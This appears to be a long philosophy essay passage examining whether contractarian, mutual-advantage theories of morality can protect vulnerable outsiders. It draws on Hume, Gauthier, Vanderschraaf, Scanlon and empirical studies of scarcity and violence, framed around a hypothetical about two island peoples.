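Fear of scarcity may matter more than hunger. The anthropologists Carol and Melvin Ember compared societies around the world in *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War* (1992) and found more war among those with a history of unpredictable natural disasters. They suggested that people fight partly to protect themselves against losses they cannot foresee. If so, fear of scarcity could cause attacks even in years when everyone has enough to eat, much as a small risk of attack did in Schelling's model.

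In *Poverty and Witch Killing* (2005), Edward Miguel compared years of extreme rainfall with other years in villages in rural Tanzania, where droughts and floods both reduce people's incomes. Villagers killed about twice as many supposed witches in the years of extreme rainfall, but other murders did not increase. Villagers have no influence over the rain, so the extreme weather very probably caused the extra killings.

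Most of the victims were elderly women, typically killed by relatives. Scarcity therefore led people to kill vulnerable members of their own families rather than strangers. Miguel suggested that regular pensions might protect old women by making them an economic asset to their households. A contractarian could explain why this might work, but the example also shows that people have little protection if their safety depends on being useful.

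Experiments on milder scarcity have had mixed results. *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2014) found that Namibian herders from areas with poorer grazing were more willing to destroy another person's earnings. But *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms* (Bartoš, 2021) found that in the lean season, farmers in northern Afghanistan shared about as much as they did after the harvest, though they were less willing to pay to punish people who didn't share. Hardship may therefore make people less willing to enforce a sharing norm before it makes them less generous.

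Scarcity can even reduce favouritism. In *The Effects of Scarcity on Cheating and In-Group Favoritism* (2019), Billur Aksoy and Marco Palma studied coffee farmers in a Guatemalan village before the harvest, when money was short, and again during it. The farmers reported the result of a die roll that nobody else saw, and higher numbers earned more money for themselves, a fellow villager or an outsider. They cheated a lot for their own benefit in both periods. During the harvest, they cheated more for fellow villagers than for outsiders, but this favouritism disappeared when money was short.

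Other kinds of hardship can bring a community together. Bauer and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, reviewed studies from more than 40 countries and found that people who had experienced wartime violence tended to cooperate more with others in their communities afterwards. There were some signs that they did so mainly with members of their own group, as the common-enemy hypothesis predicts.

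The farmers in Guatemala and Afghanistan were not choosing between killing and starving, so these experiments don't contradict the findings from California. Together, the studies suggest that severe scarcity can make killing more common, but not that ordinary poverty makes people hate outsiders. A person's risk also seems to depend on how easy they are to kill and whether anyone will punish the killers.

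### Is concern for outsiders a luxury?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell have a theory of when people extend moral concern beyond their own group. They start from the fact that many people now think infants, severely disabled people and at least some animals matter morally for their own sake, whether or not they can cooperate or pose a threat. Buchanan and Powell argue that standard evolutionary explanations cannot account for this concern, because those explanations imply that people would care mainly about relatives and useful partners.

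Buchanan and Powell direct this argument against evolutionary conservatives, who think that inherited human psychology tightly limits how far moral concern can expand. They reply that hostility to outsiders is adaptively plastic, meaning that it develops in some environments but not in others. Some water fleas, for example, grow protective spines only when they detect chemicals from predators. On this theory, people exclude outsiders when conditions are harsh, or when enough people believe they are. When people feel safe and prosperous, they can care about strangers who will never be useful to them, a concern that Buchanan and Powell call a "luxury good".

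Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, replies that this concedes too much. The places where people most need protection from persecution and massacre are often poor and violent. If concern for outsiders depends on prosperity and peace, it will be missing where it could save the most lives, and conservatives would be right in the cases that matter most. This dependence is also circular, because people need security before they can become more inclusive, but inclusiveness is partly meant to make them secure.

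This is a fair criticism of the theory's practical value, but it doesn't show the theory is false. The Guatemalan results are a more direct challenge, because the farmers favoured their own village when they had plenty but not when money was short. One village is not enough to refute the theory, though, and a regular lean season may not frighten people the way a war or an epidemic would.

Sauer proposes two ways out of the circle. One is to change what people find disgusting instead of widening their sympathies. He thinks disgust at other groups often causes more mistreatment than a lack of sympathy does, and that it can change very quickly. Societies have stopped being disgusted by interracial marriage, for example, without everyone first learning to love humanity in general. This could protect outsiders who have nothing to offer, since people can stop finding someone disgusting without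 expecting any benefit. But disgust is not the only motive for killing. The starving band in the valley would want its neighbours' food even if it felt no disgust towards them.

The other way is to build institutions that make people's limited sympathies matter less. A market lets millions of strangers benefit each other even if none of them cares about the rest. Democracy gives ambitious politicians a reason to serve the majority. Sauer is right that such institutions can achieve far more cooperation than sympathy alone. But a market gives people a reason to value those who have something to sell or money to spend, and an election gives politicians a reason to value those who can vote. These institutions do much less for people like the Greens, who have nothing to trade and no vote on the Purples' island.

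Buchanan and Powell's theory also challenges accounts that tie moral concern to strategic usefulness. If many people in safe societies sincerely care about those who cannot cooperate, usefulness cannot fully explain the morality people actually have. This is a bigger problem for Binmore, whose theory aims to describe that morality, than for Gauthier, who can treat this concern as a feeling that some people have and others lack.

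The theory and the contractarian account also make different predictions. If people's concern for others depends on how useful those others are, they should keep protecting a valuable trading partner in hard times and neglect useless strangers even in good times. If it depends on how secure people feel, they may turn against useful neighbours when they feel threatened and protect useless strangers when they feel safe. I suspect both usefulness and security matter, but existing studies rarely separate their effects. The studies also cannot show that the Greens would have less of a right to live if the Purples became frightened.

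Since the Purples are rich and safe, Buchanan and Powell would expect many of them to care about the Greens, and some do want to attempt a rescue. The Hobbists could warn these people that the Greens were competing for scarce resources, without having to persuade them that useless strangers don't matter. If enough Purples came to see the Greens as a threat, their concern might fade before anyone on their island went hungry.

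## Can the account explain the moral status of those who cannot cooperate?

If the Purples stopped caring about the Greens, a theory of mutual advantage would offer nothing to replace that concern. Hume saw this difficulty in 1751. In the section of his *Enquiry* on famine and war, he imagines creatures who live among humans and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could have no rights or property. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would protect them.

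According to what philosophers now call the vulnerability objection, rules for mutual advantage give nothing to those who cannot contribute to it. Someone has moral status if they matter morally for their own sake, so that others can wrong them. Most people think that a baby with a fatal illness has moral status, although she will never do anything useful for anyone. If moral rules are terms of cooperation, it is hard to explain why she has it.

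The account covers many people who are helpless only for a time. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) points out that everybody sleeps, so everybody gains from a rule that protects sleepers. Most children will contribute later, and most old people contributed earlier. The hard cases are people who will always take more than they can give. *Sharing with the vulnerable* (Eriksson, 2022) adds that people can be vulnerable in a second way, by being unable to threaten or inconvenience anyone. A poor farmer who is good at stealing can at least demand something in return for stopping. The Greens are healthy adults who support themselves, but in relation to the Purples they are vulnerable in both ways.

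### Who falls outside

Hume says that animals are plainly in the position of his weak creatures. He adds that European settlers were so superior to native peoples that they were tempted to imagine themselves "on the same footing" with them as with animals, and threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording suggests that the settlers were wrong, but he doesn't explain why. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, finds it hard to see how Hume could show that they were unjust as well as inhumane. If Hume replied that native peoples could in fact fight and trade, it would follow that the settlers' conduct became less unjust as their weapons improved.

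Women are Hume's other example. He says that men acting together are strong enough everywhere to keep women without property, but that women can usually break up the men's alliance through charm and persuasion. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, thinks he had women in mind all along. She also points out that children can have rights under rules they had no part in making. On her charitable reading, Hume means only that the strong may leave the weak out of their rules, which is a milder claim than that the weak have no rights but still leaves them without assured protection.

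A whole people can be in the same position. Hume describes rules of justice that begin in the family and spread to a society of several families. If that society has no contact with any other, the rules lose their force when carried "one step farther". He adds that the boundaries of justice widen as societies begin to deal with each other for mutual advantage. This is a plausible history of how moral concern grows, and it fits the Nuer fairly well. But the Purples and Greens have had no dealings, so the Greens are still outside the boundaries of justice when the first Purple ship arrives.

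Gauthier accepted the consequence more openly than Hume did. He wrote in 1986 that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". *Contractarianism and cooperation* (Stark 2009) quotes a passage in which Gauthier worries about medical advances that transfer more and more to people who lower the average level of well-being. He is mainly worried about disabled people whose care takes more than they could ever produce, not the old, who have earned their care by working. He says these disabled people are not party to the moral relationships his theory supports.

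Gauthier tells readers who find this shocking to trust theory over intuition, and to ask what weight an intuition can have if morality is to be part of rational choice. This is consistent with his project, but in 1979 he relied on the same kind of intuition when he said that killing the Greens would be wrong.

Allen Buchanan gave the objection a general form in 1990. He contrasted justice as reciprocity, which bases a person's claims on what they can contribute, with subject-centred justice, which bases claims on features of the person, such as their needs. Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) raised the objection on behalf of three groups: disabled people, people in other countries, and animals. She argued that social contract theories conflate two questions, who makes the rules and whom the rules are for. Baier's point about children illustrates how the answers can differ.

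Nussbaum's second group matters most for outsiders. Some people argue that we may favour our fellow citizens because we produce a surplus together. As Eriksson explains, Robert Goodin objected in 1988 that contributors and citizens are not the same people. Many foreigners contribute through chains of production, while small children and some disabled people at home don't. Applied consistently, the argument would include the foreign worker but exclude the citizen's disabled child, and it would still exclude the Greens.

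### Big and Little

Carlsmith reduces the problem to two men, Big and Little. Each can make one happy day for himself or give two to the other. If they cooperate, each gets two days instead of one. But Big can instead get three happy days by burning Little alive.

If Big cares only about himself, nothing in Gauthier's theory stops him from killing Little. Cooperation gives Big two days at most, so he has no reason to agree to it. A constrained maximizer gives up the gains from cheating a partner, but he doesn't have to cooperate with someone who is worth more to him dead. Carlsmith reads the Lockean proviso as covering only people who intend to cooperate, so it doesn't protect Little either. A veil of ignorance would protect Little, but Gauthier's bargainers know who they are.

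Little is useful in this example, since he would give Big twice what Big could make alone, but Big burns him because that gives Big even more. The less Little can offer, the smaller the gain that would lead Big to burn him. If Little could give Big only 1.1 happy days, Big would burn him for 1.2. So the objection also covers productive people, whenever someone much stronger would gain more by using them or what they own in some other way.

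Carlsmith also notices that moral status on this account depends on how well people can detect cheats. Gauthier's agents become trustworthy because others would notice if they were only pretending. They have less reason to be sincere with someone who is easy to fool, so the same person could have moral status in relation to a clumsy con artist and none in relation to a skilled one. This conflicts with the ordinary view that being better at deception doesn't give someone more right to rob people.

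Hobbes might reply that even the weakest can kill the strongest. Stark answers that this is plainly false of infants and severely disabled people, whatever alliances others can form. It is also false of a people who cannot cross the ocean to reach their attackers. Defenders of mutual advantage therefore need a reply that works when some people really are too weak to threaten others. In the case of the Greens, that reply has to justify protecting weak outsiders even if nobody in the stronger group loves them.

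### Kindness without justice

Hume's own reply is that we owe humanity to the weak, even if we don't owe them justice. Sugden argues that Hume considered these obligations as serious as those of justice, though they can sound like charity offered in place of rights. In the *Treatise*, Hume says a father has a duty to care for his children and a rich man has a duty to give some of his surplus to people in need. Sugden thinks Hume would have considered the father's duty as strict as the duty to repay a debt. Parishes in eighteenth-century Britain were legally required to support the destitute, and taxed property to do so, which suggests people did not regard such help as optional.

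On Sugden's reading of Hume, the two kinds of obligation have different causes. People naturally feel for a hungry child and disapprove of a parent who neglects her. They have no similar feeling about repaying a rich man's loan, so Hume needs a longer explanation of why they disapprove of someone who fails to repay it. In his view, self-interest first leads people to set up the rules of property and promising. They later disapprove of breaches because they sympathise with the people harmed. If "justice" refers only to rules that arose in this second way, the weak can fall outside it without people being free to treat them however they like.

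This is a good defence of Hume, and it covers some outsiders. Hume's obligation also binds people who feel nothing. He says people blame someone who fails to relieve the miserable because the failure shows a lack of natural humanity. An observer who sympathised with the Greens could therefore condemn the Hobbists for their indifference, which a theory of mutual advantage doesn't allow.

But if nobody on the Purples' island felt any sympathy for the Greens, no Purple would condemn the attack or try to stop it. Hume's settlers, who threw off humanity along with justice, show how easily this can happen. It is also unclear how much gentle treatment would help a people without rights to their own food. If the Greens must hand over whatever the Purples want, the Purples could take their harvest without striking anyone, and the Greens would starve. Hume would presumably say that humanity forbids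 this too, but then humanity would have to provide most of the protection that property rights provide among equals.

The reply is also unavailable to anyone who wants to derive all of morality from self-interest. Once a contractarian adds humanity as a separate source of obligation, game theory explains only part of morality, and that part does not include the rule against killing the helpless.

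### Vanderschraaf's Provider-Recipient game

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Peter Vanderschraaf (2011) tries to show that rules for mutual advantage can protect the helpless without outside support. He argues that the objection assumes a Contribution Requirement, according to which only those who can and do contribute may share in the surplus, and he thinks the theory can do without it. A society has to withhold benefits from people who refuse to contribute, or everyone would be tempted to refuse, but it need not withhold them from people who are unable to contribute, because they aren't refusing anything.

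He supports this with a repeated game, which he develops in his book *Strategic Justice* and which Eriksson sets out in detail. In each round, people meet in pairs. One person, the provider, produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other, the recipient. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the good, while an inactive recipient, who might be ill or injured, can do nothing. Chance assigns the roles, so an able person will be a provider in some rounds, an active recipient in others and inactive in the rest.

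Everyone follows the same strategy:

- A provider offers half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one.
- An active recipient accepts any offer from an innocent provider and rejects every offer from a guilty one, however generous.
- A person becomes guilty by offering less than half to someone innocent.

Later partners can punish a greedy provider even though an inactive recipient cannot. They will offer the provider nothing and will destroy what the provider produces whenever they can.

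This illustrative example shows why able people might accept these rules. Suppose ten people form five pairs in each round. Five are providers, two are active recipients, two are temporarily inactive, and one is permanently inactive. The nine able people take turns in the first three roles. A whole good is worth 1, and half a good is worth √½, or about 0.71, because food is worth more to people who have less of it.

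| Rule that providers follow | Average payoff to an able person | Average payoff to the permanently inactive person |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.56 | 0 |
| Share only with active recipients | 0.65 | 0 |
| Share with everyone | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Share with everyone except the permanently inactive person | 0.74 | 0 |

Able people do better under a rule of sharing with everyone than under either of the first two rules, because they gain more when they are ill themselves than they give up when they meet an inactive partner.

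The punishment also makes it rational to comply. A provider who keeps everything gains 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 in that round. Afterwards she gets nothing as a recipient, and as a provider she keeps her product only when her partner is inactive. Her average falls from 0.71 to 0.33, a loss of about 0.37 in every later round. With the discount factor δ from the earlier repeated games, sharing is worthwhile if

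0.37 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.29,

which is true when δ is at least about 0.44.

Vanderschraaf also considers an unlucky person who meets only inactive recipients whenever she is a provider. He finds that she still gains from universal sharing if she is inactive herself more than 29.29% of the time. The payoffs above give the same figure if she is a provider in all her active rounds. Let q be the share of rounds in which she is inactive. Universal sharing gives her √½ in every round. Sharing only with active recipients gives her 1 when she is active and 0 when she isn't, for an average of 1 − q. Universal sharing is therefore better for her if q is above 1 − √½, or about 0.2929.

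### When people can tell who will never contribute

The last row of the table shows the difficulty. Eriksson accepts that able people have reason to insure themselves against periods of illness. But if they can identify people who will never contribute, they do better by sharing only with everyone else. In the example, this raises an able person's average from 0.71 to 0.74. The insurance argument gives able people no reason to share with the permanently inactive person, because none of them will ever be in that person's place.

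The threat of punishment doesn't solve this. The able people could decide that refusing a permanently inactive partner doesn't make anyone guilty, and this narrower rule would be equally stable. The folk theorem implies that a suitable system of punishment can support almost any pattern of sharing. Eriksson asks why self-interested people would choose a system that forces them to share with someone when they would all do better without it.

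Vanderschraaf has a partial answer. If universal sharing is already the rule, no able person gains by breaking it alone. All nine would have to change the rule together, and they might never do so. The custom could therefore protect a disabled neighbour for a long time, even among selfish people, but only until they notice and act on an opportunity that would benefit them all.

Eriksson suggests another explanation of why people share. Over human history, it may have taken too much attention to work out who was permanently disabled, who was ill for a season, and who could contribute in some unexpected way. A general habit of sharing could then have benefited people more than a selective one. This plausibly explains where a kind intuition came from, but it applies much less well to outsiders, who are often easy to recognise by their language, dress or territory. The Purples can easily identify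 the Greens, who live across the ocean. The Purples also have no need to insure themselves against becoming Greens, because that will never happen.

Eriksson also thinks that dropping the Contribution Requirement makes Vanderschraaf's theory a different kind of theory. Vanderschraaf criticises Gauthier for building something like Lockean natural rights into the starting point of a bargain that was supposed to produce them. But a rule that everyone gets a share unless they refuse to help is also a moral assumption, and self-interested contributors have no reason to make it. This seems right. Vanderschraaf shows that such a rule can be stable, but mutual advantage gives no reason to choose it over the narrower one.

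Sugden reaches a similar conclusion, although he designed the game that Vanderschraaf adapted. He based his version on working-class communities in Britain before the welfare state, where workers took up a collection for a colleague who was ill or injured. A worker who failed to contribute lost the right to be helped until he contributed again. Sugden agrees that such a scheme can also support members who can never pay, as long as there are not too many of them. But he denies that this relationship is mutually advantageous, because two self-interested people would never make such a deal if only one of them could help the other.

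He thinks the rule comes to cover the helpless in a different way. Once people accept that everyone who is well should contribute, they can easily come to accept that this applies only to those who can. They may also think it inhumane to deny such important insurance to a neighbour who cannot contribute through no fault of her own. The ordinary penalties then keep the wider rule in place. People who accept a rule against killing each other could extend it to strangers through the same process. But they could also take the rule to protect only their own group, as the Nuer did when they paid compensation only for deaths within the tribe.

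### Is it enough that the weak might be protected?

The philosopher Jeppe von Platz argues that Vanderschraaf's game doesn't answer the objection even if it works. The game shows that rules for mutual advantage can include concern for the vulnerable in some situations, but the objection says that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations. A single example of stable sharing would refute the claim that selfish people could never protect the helpless, but the critics don't need to make that claim.

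Van Schoelandt, who is more sympathetic to Vanderschraaf, distinguishes three complaints: that the theory cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. He thinks Vanderschraaf's example answers the first. He concedes the second, and says defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to demand from a conception of justice. He thinks the third needs further research into the conditions that make inclusion more likely.

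No moral theory can guarantee that people will behave well, and it would be unfair to reject Vanderschraaf's because murderers might ignore it. But a theory can guarantee certain people a right to live, whether or not anyone respects that right. Vanderschraaf's theory doesn't guarantee the Greens this right. If the Purples settle on a rule that leaves the Greens out, and each Purple does best to follow it, the Greens have no complaint of justice under the theory.

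Vanderschraaf thinks that once the Contribution Requirement is dropped, the real danger is that the theory will include too much, since a society might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals. This worry has the same source as the worry that the theory excludes those who cannot contribute. If mutual advantage is compatible with protecting almost anybody, and also with protecting only those who contribute, then something else has to determine who counts.

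### Being useful or being loved

Another response is that fewer people are useless than the objection assumes. Eriksson agrees that disability depends partly on how a society is arranged. People who cannot walk are much less limited where buildings have ramps, and someone with a severe physical disability may be a brilliant physicist. But self-interested people will build the ramps, or pay for rehabilitation, only if they expect to get back more than they spend. The Purples could likewise help the Greens develop something worth trading, but they will prefer to seize the Greens' resources if they would gain more that way.

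Some writers instead broaden what counts as a contribution. One suggestion is that severely disabled people contribute by trusting others, which makes society more trusting. Eriksson replies that able people can do this too, and that disabled people vary in how trusting they are, just as others do. Another suggestion is that everybody can contribute by obeying the law or leaving others in peace. Eriksson objects that this may earn a person peace in return but not food, and many disabled people need a share of what others produce.

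That objection doesn't apply to the Greens, who mostly need the Purples to leave them alone. But a promise of peace is worth something only if the people making it could break it, so the less harm a people can do, the less it can get in return for peace. The Purples are already safe from the Greens, so they gain nothing if the Greens promise not to attack.

Some of the weak have a better chance of protection because someone cares about them. If Big loved Little, burning him would make Big worse off. More often, the person who cares is a third party whose cooperation matters to the strong. Parents of a disabled child, for example, may refuse to join any scheme that neglects her. Philosophers call the child's moral standing secondary because it depends on the standing of people who can bargain for her. In *Contractarianism, Other-Regarding Attitudes, and the Moral Standing of Nonhuman Animals*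 (2007), Andrew Cohen argues that people who care about animals can agree to rules that protect them, and that claims arising indirectly in this way can be as strict as the claims people have against each other. On this kind of view, moral standing comes in degrees, since the parties can agree to protect some beings more fully than others.

Some of the Greens have sympathisers among the Purples, who could save the Greens by offering the other Purples food not to attack. Suppose there are 100 Purples, and the attack would bring each of them 2 units of food. Thirty care about the Greens, and each would give up to 5 units to prevent the attack. Together they can offer 150 units to the other seventy, who would gain only 140 by attacking, so a bargain is possible. If only twenty-five cared, they could offer 125 units, which is less than the 150 the other seventy-five would gain. Scarcity also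 makes the Greens harder to protect. If food became so valuable that the attack was worth 3 units to each Purple, the other seventy would gain 210, and thirty sympathisers would be too few unless they were willing to give more.

Eriksson has several objections to relying on love. A disabled child may lose her protection when her parents die. A person whose life depends on making someone else feel loved is easy to abuse. Some people also have the bad luck to live among those whom nobody could love. Cohen can answer part of this, because a rule that parents secure for their own children may cover other children too, and may outlast the parents. But the agreement has to begin with somebody who cares. If nobody in the stronger group loves an outsider, no party will ask for the outsider to have moral standing, even though the theory could offer the highest grade of it.

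### Changing the contract

Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, instead changes the contract itself. Stark calls Rawls's theory contractarian in her title, but it is a form of contractualism. Rawls still sets disabled people aside at the start by assuming that all citizens can cooperate fully over a complete life, and he hopes to deal with other cases later. He takes it as obvious that we have "a duty towards all human beings, however severely handicapped", but the parties to his contract know that they don't represent anyone too disabled to take part.

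The simplest change would be to drop this assumption altogether. Stark thinks that would make Rawls's difference principle insensitive to whether people have contributed and whether they have unusual needs. It could also raise a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. If any benefit to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to people who remain better off, a society might have to impoverish nearly everyone to pay for treatment that barely keeps one patient alive.

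Stark therefore divides the choice into two stages. In the first, the parties know that they represent people who can cooperate, and they choose the difference principle to govern what cooperators produce. In the second, they design a constitution and must imagine that they might be too disabled to contribute. To be secure in that case, they guarantee a social minimum as high and comprehensive as the difference principle allows. It covers food, clothing, shelter, transport and similar needs, although Stark leaves health care aside. The parties act as trustees for people who cannot reason about principles at all.

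Unlike Eriksson's selfish contributors, these parties cannot leave out the permanently disabled, because they don't know whether they themselves are disabled. Stark later defends separate principles for the two groups on the ground that they face different dangers. People who cooperate need protection from exploitation by their partners, while those who can't need protection from neglect and loss of standing. In her view, both groups have claims of justice because such claims depend on being a person, not on being productive.

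*An Incomplete Inclusion of Non-Cooperators into a Rawlsian Theory of Justice* objects that Stark gives no standard for judging when the minimum is adequate. Rawls could ask what people need in order to cooperate and pursue their aims, but that test doesn't fit someone who will never be able to cooperate and may have no settled aims. The paper also shows that Stark starts from the wish to include disabled people and asks how Rawls's theory could include them. She does not try to persuade someone who denies that disabled people have any claim.

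That is a reasonable way to improve a contractualist theory, but it doesn't solve the problem for a contractarian one. It also doesn't yet protect the Greens, because Stark's parties imagine becoming disabled but not belonging to another society. A Purple convention could follow her procedure, provide generously for every disabled Purple, and still vote to attack the Greens.

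## Does the account give the right reason not to kill?

Suppose the Greens had ships and weapons, and the Purples left them alone for fear of retaliation. A theory of mutual advantage would then forbid attacking them, but only because an attack would leave the Purples worse off. Most people would say it is wrong to kill the Greens because the Greens would lose their lives. This objection, that contractarians give the wrong reason, applies even when they reach the right verdict.

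Carlsmith gives the example of a bored egoist who finds a homeless man asleep in an alley, beats him up for fun and gets away with it. If Gauthier's contract fully protects the homeless man, the egoist has made a mistake, but a complicated one about his own welfare. He would have done better as the kind of person others could safely make agreements with. In this account, the homeless man's suffering matters only because it explains why he would have insisted on a ban. Carlsmith compares the egoist's mistake to ordering the wrong dish or saving too little for retirement.

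But guilt is normally about the suffering a person has caused. People also don't blame imprudence the way they blame violence. Someone who relies on a homeopath instead of having chemotherapy may lose far more than the egoist did, but people don't think they deserve punishment for it.

### Wanting to and having to

The philosopher H. A. Prichard made the general point in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912). He considered why we should keep our promises when we will lose by it. A philosopher might convince us that we will gain in the end, but Prichard thought this "only makes us want to keep them" and does not show that we ought to. He thought Plato and Mill had both made the mistake of arguing this way.

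Prichard's complaint is about what makes an act right, not about the motive for doing it. He says that people who pay their bills for fear of the county court have still done what they ought to do, though not in the way they ought to do it. By the same reasoning, a Purple who spares the Greens out of fear may be acting rightly. The objection is that fear can't be what makes it right, since the Purples would still have a duty to spare the Greens if they stopped being afraid.

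Self-interest also leaves out what the philosopher Stephen Darwall, in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, calls second-personal reasons, which depend on a claim somebody has the authority to make on you. A man who tells his attacker to stop is making such a claim, not giving advice about the attacker's long-term prospects. A contract can explain some of this authority, because people who have made an agreement can hold each other to it, but it gives none to people outside the agreement.

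Nicholas Southwood, who calls both kinds of contract theory "contractualism", proposed two tests for them in a 2010 book. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality*, a theory must fit what morality is like, including its concern for others, and it must explain moral facts without assuming them. Southwood thinks Hobbesian theories fail the first test. Bocchiola (2015) quotes his complaint that their picture of the moral point of view is "implausibly personal and partial". Hogan's *Grounding Deliberative Contractualism* (2016) explains that, for Southwood, part of morality is that people deserve certain treatment whatever their status, ability or power. But these determine how well people do in a bargain.

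Southwood thinks Scanlon's theory fails the second test. If people can reasonably reject a principle only because it permits something wrong, their rejecting it can't explain why the act is wrong. Southwood instead proposes that morality is the code everyone would agree to if they deliberated together perfectly, which includes being sincere and open to each other's arguments. Hogan replies that this kind of deliberation already has moral ideas built into it, so Southwood's theory is circular too.

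Even Gauthier may have assumed some of what he wanted to prove. In *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Uzan-Milofsky (2006) argues that Gauthier's bargainers are already impartial because they pursue mutual advantage instead of their own advantage. On this reading, Gauthier moved still closer to Rawls in the 1990s, when he replaced bargainers with deliberators.

### One reason or two?

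Suppose a man kills a member of his own band to get a knife, and later kills a member of another band for the same purpose. Most people would say both killings were wrong because of what they did to the victims. A contractarian has to explain them separately. The first killing damages trust within the band. The second is a mistake only if the other band can retaliate or has something to trade; otherwise, there may be no reason against it.

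Suppose the man shoots someone in the dark, believing the victim is from his own band, and learns in the morning that the victim came from a people too weak to help or harm him. If killing is wrong only because it harms the killer's interests, he should be relieved to find that he did nothing wrong. But the discovery doesn't seem to change what he did to the person he shot.

Prichard noticed that only some duties depend on a special relationship. A duty to repay a kindness exists because of what the other person did, and would not exist otherwise. The duty not to hurt someone's feelings requires only that both people are human beings in the same world. If so, the duty not to kill surely requires no more than that.

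Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, draws a similar distinction. People need conventions to settle what counts as an invasion of privacy, and adding a trivial amount of pollution is often wrong only if a convention forbids it. But a person has reason to object to being killed whether or not anyone has accepted a rule against it. General acceptance of the rule also assures people that they can live without constantly guarding against attack. This seems right, and it explains why the parties to a contract would want to ban killing in the first place.

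A contractarian could reply that one act can be wrong for several reasons. Killing a friend is also a betrayal, so the two cases need not be exactly alike. That is true, but both killings are still wrong for a reason they share. The contractarian could also point out that many people have not seen these killings as alike. The Nuer paid compensation for one and not the other. This is better evidence about how people behave than about what the victims were owed, but it means a critic can't claim that everyone shares the intuition.

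The main disagreement is whether the victim's reason to object is also a reason for the killer not to kill. Scanlon calls his view interactive, because what can be justified to one person depends partly on the reasons other people have. He contrasts this with the views of Gauthier and the philosopher Gerald Gaus, on which other people's reasons count for someone only if she cares about those people or their likely actions affect her. According to Scanlon, this lets a single citizen block a moral requirement to help people she thinks undeserving. Gaus believes that respect for each person requires such a veto, but Scanlon asks whether it respects the people who need the help.

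The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argues that weighing everyone's reasons as Scanlon does leads to an extremely demanding duty to help those in need. A Purple who accepted Scanlon's view might have to make large sacrifices to rescue the Greens, and Scanlon admits that he finds such conclusions a problem. But the Purples can see a reason not to kill anyone without first settling how much help they owe.

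### A machine that can bargain

Mutual advantage can also give moral standing to things that don't seem to deserve it. Carlsmith imagines a system with no conscious experience that strongly "prefers" that nobody take gummy bears into a certain patch of desert, even if it would never find out. If people gain enough by cooperating with it, then on Gauthier's theory they have the same type of reason to keep gummy bears out of the desert as to leave the homeless man alone, and they should feel the same type of guilt if they don't. Carlsmith asks whether rocks or corporations would become people if they could bargain and had enough to offer.

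A contractarian might answer that people already keep agreements with corporations without believing that corporations have feelings. But breaking such an agreement usually harms employees, customers or owners, and the machine in the desert has none of these. Carlsmith has some sympathy for the contractarian. He imagines meeting aliens who share none of our values and may not even be conscious, but who cooperate when they could have attacked, and he says he would think of them as friends of a kind. Perhaps fair dealing deserves something in return, but it would be surprising if it deserved the same moral protection that a sleeping man has against being beaten.

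### Sentience and personhood

The usual alternative bases moral status on what someone is like rather than on what they can offer. Some philosophers appeal to sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. Others appeal to personhood, roughly the capacity to weigh reasons and act on them.

| Does this individual have moral status? | Mutual advantage | Sentience | Personhood |
|---|---|---|---|
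| A useful trading partner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One of the Greens | No | Yes | Yes |
| A baby with a fatal illness | Only if others bargain for her | Yes | Not on a strict definition |
| A dog | Only if others bargain for it | Yes | No |
| The machine in the desert | Yes | No | Only if persons need not be conscious |

Either sentience or personhood would give the Greens the same status as the Purples, and for the same reason, but neither is a complete answer. Prichard pointed out that if the badness of pain were the reason not to hurt others, it would be just as good a reason not to hurt ourselves. Yet we call people who needlessly hurt themselves foolish rather than wicked. Personhood can explain the difference, since a person has a say over their own body that nobody else has, but it does not cover the baby. Many people therefore think both properties matter.

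A contractarian can ask why the Greens' ability to feel pain or weigh reasons should influence someone who doesn't care about it. The Hobbists already know that the Greens can do both. If being rational means pursuing what one cares about, a Hobbist who ignores these facts makes no mistake. Moral realists reply that the Greens' lives give the Hobbist a reason whether he cares or not, and that he is failing to see it. Contractarians find such a reason mysterious, unlike a reason of self-interest. Carlsmith credits Gauthier with at least looking for something to say to an agent who cares only about making paperclips.

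Prichard thought no further answer was needed. He held that a person who fully understands the situation sees directly what they ought to do, just as they see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. Scanlon thinks it is fair to ask what reason anyone has to do what morality requires. He answers that we have good reason to want to live with others on terms that take everyone's reasons into account. When critics say this doesn't go deep enough, he replies that he can't see how to go deeper and calls claims about reasons "the bedrock (or perhaps I should say the shifting sand)", which is unlikely to persuade a Hobbist.

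But contractarians have a similar problem, because self-interest also depends on what a person cares about. If Laura doesn't care what happens to her next year, the threat of losing Claudia's future cooperation gives her no reason to be honest. A contractarian can say that most people care about their future, but most people also care to some extent about other people's pain. A contractarian can't give the Hobbists a reason not to attack either, since the Purples would gain by attacking. An appeal to the Greens' lives may not persuade the Hobbists, but it at least identifies what is wrong with killing the Greens.

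### Can cooperation create real concern?

In "The Liberal Individual", a chapter of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier suggests that people who start cooperating out of self-interest come to care about each other if the terms are good, especially when they do things together that none could do alone, such as playing in an orchestra. Carlsmith compares this with friendship. Two people may become friends only because each enjoys the other's company, and later make sacrifices for each other. He adds that keeping track of what partners want takes effort, and that it may be simpler to care about it than to keep working out how it affects oneself.

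This is believable, and the German soldier who apologised for the shelling is a small example. Such concern could also outlast its usefulness, as when an orchestra keeps visiting a violinist who can no longer play.

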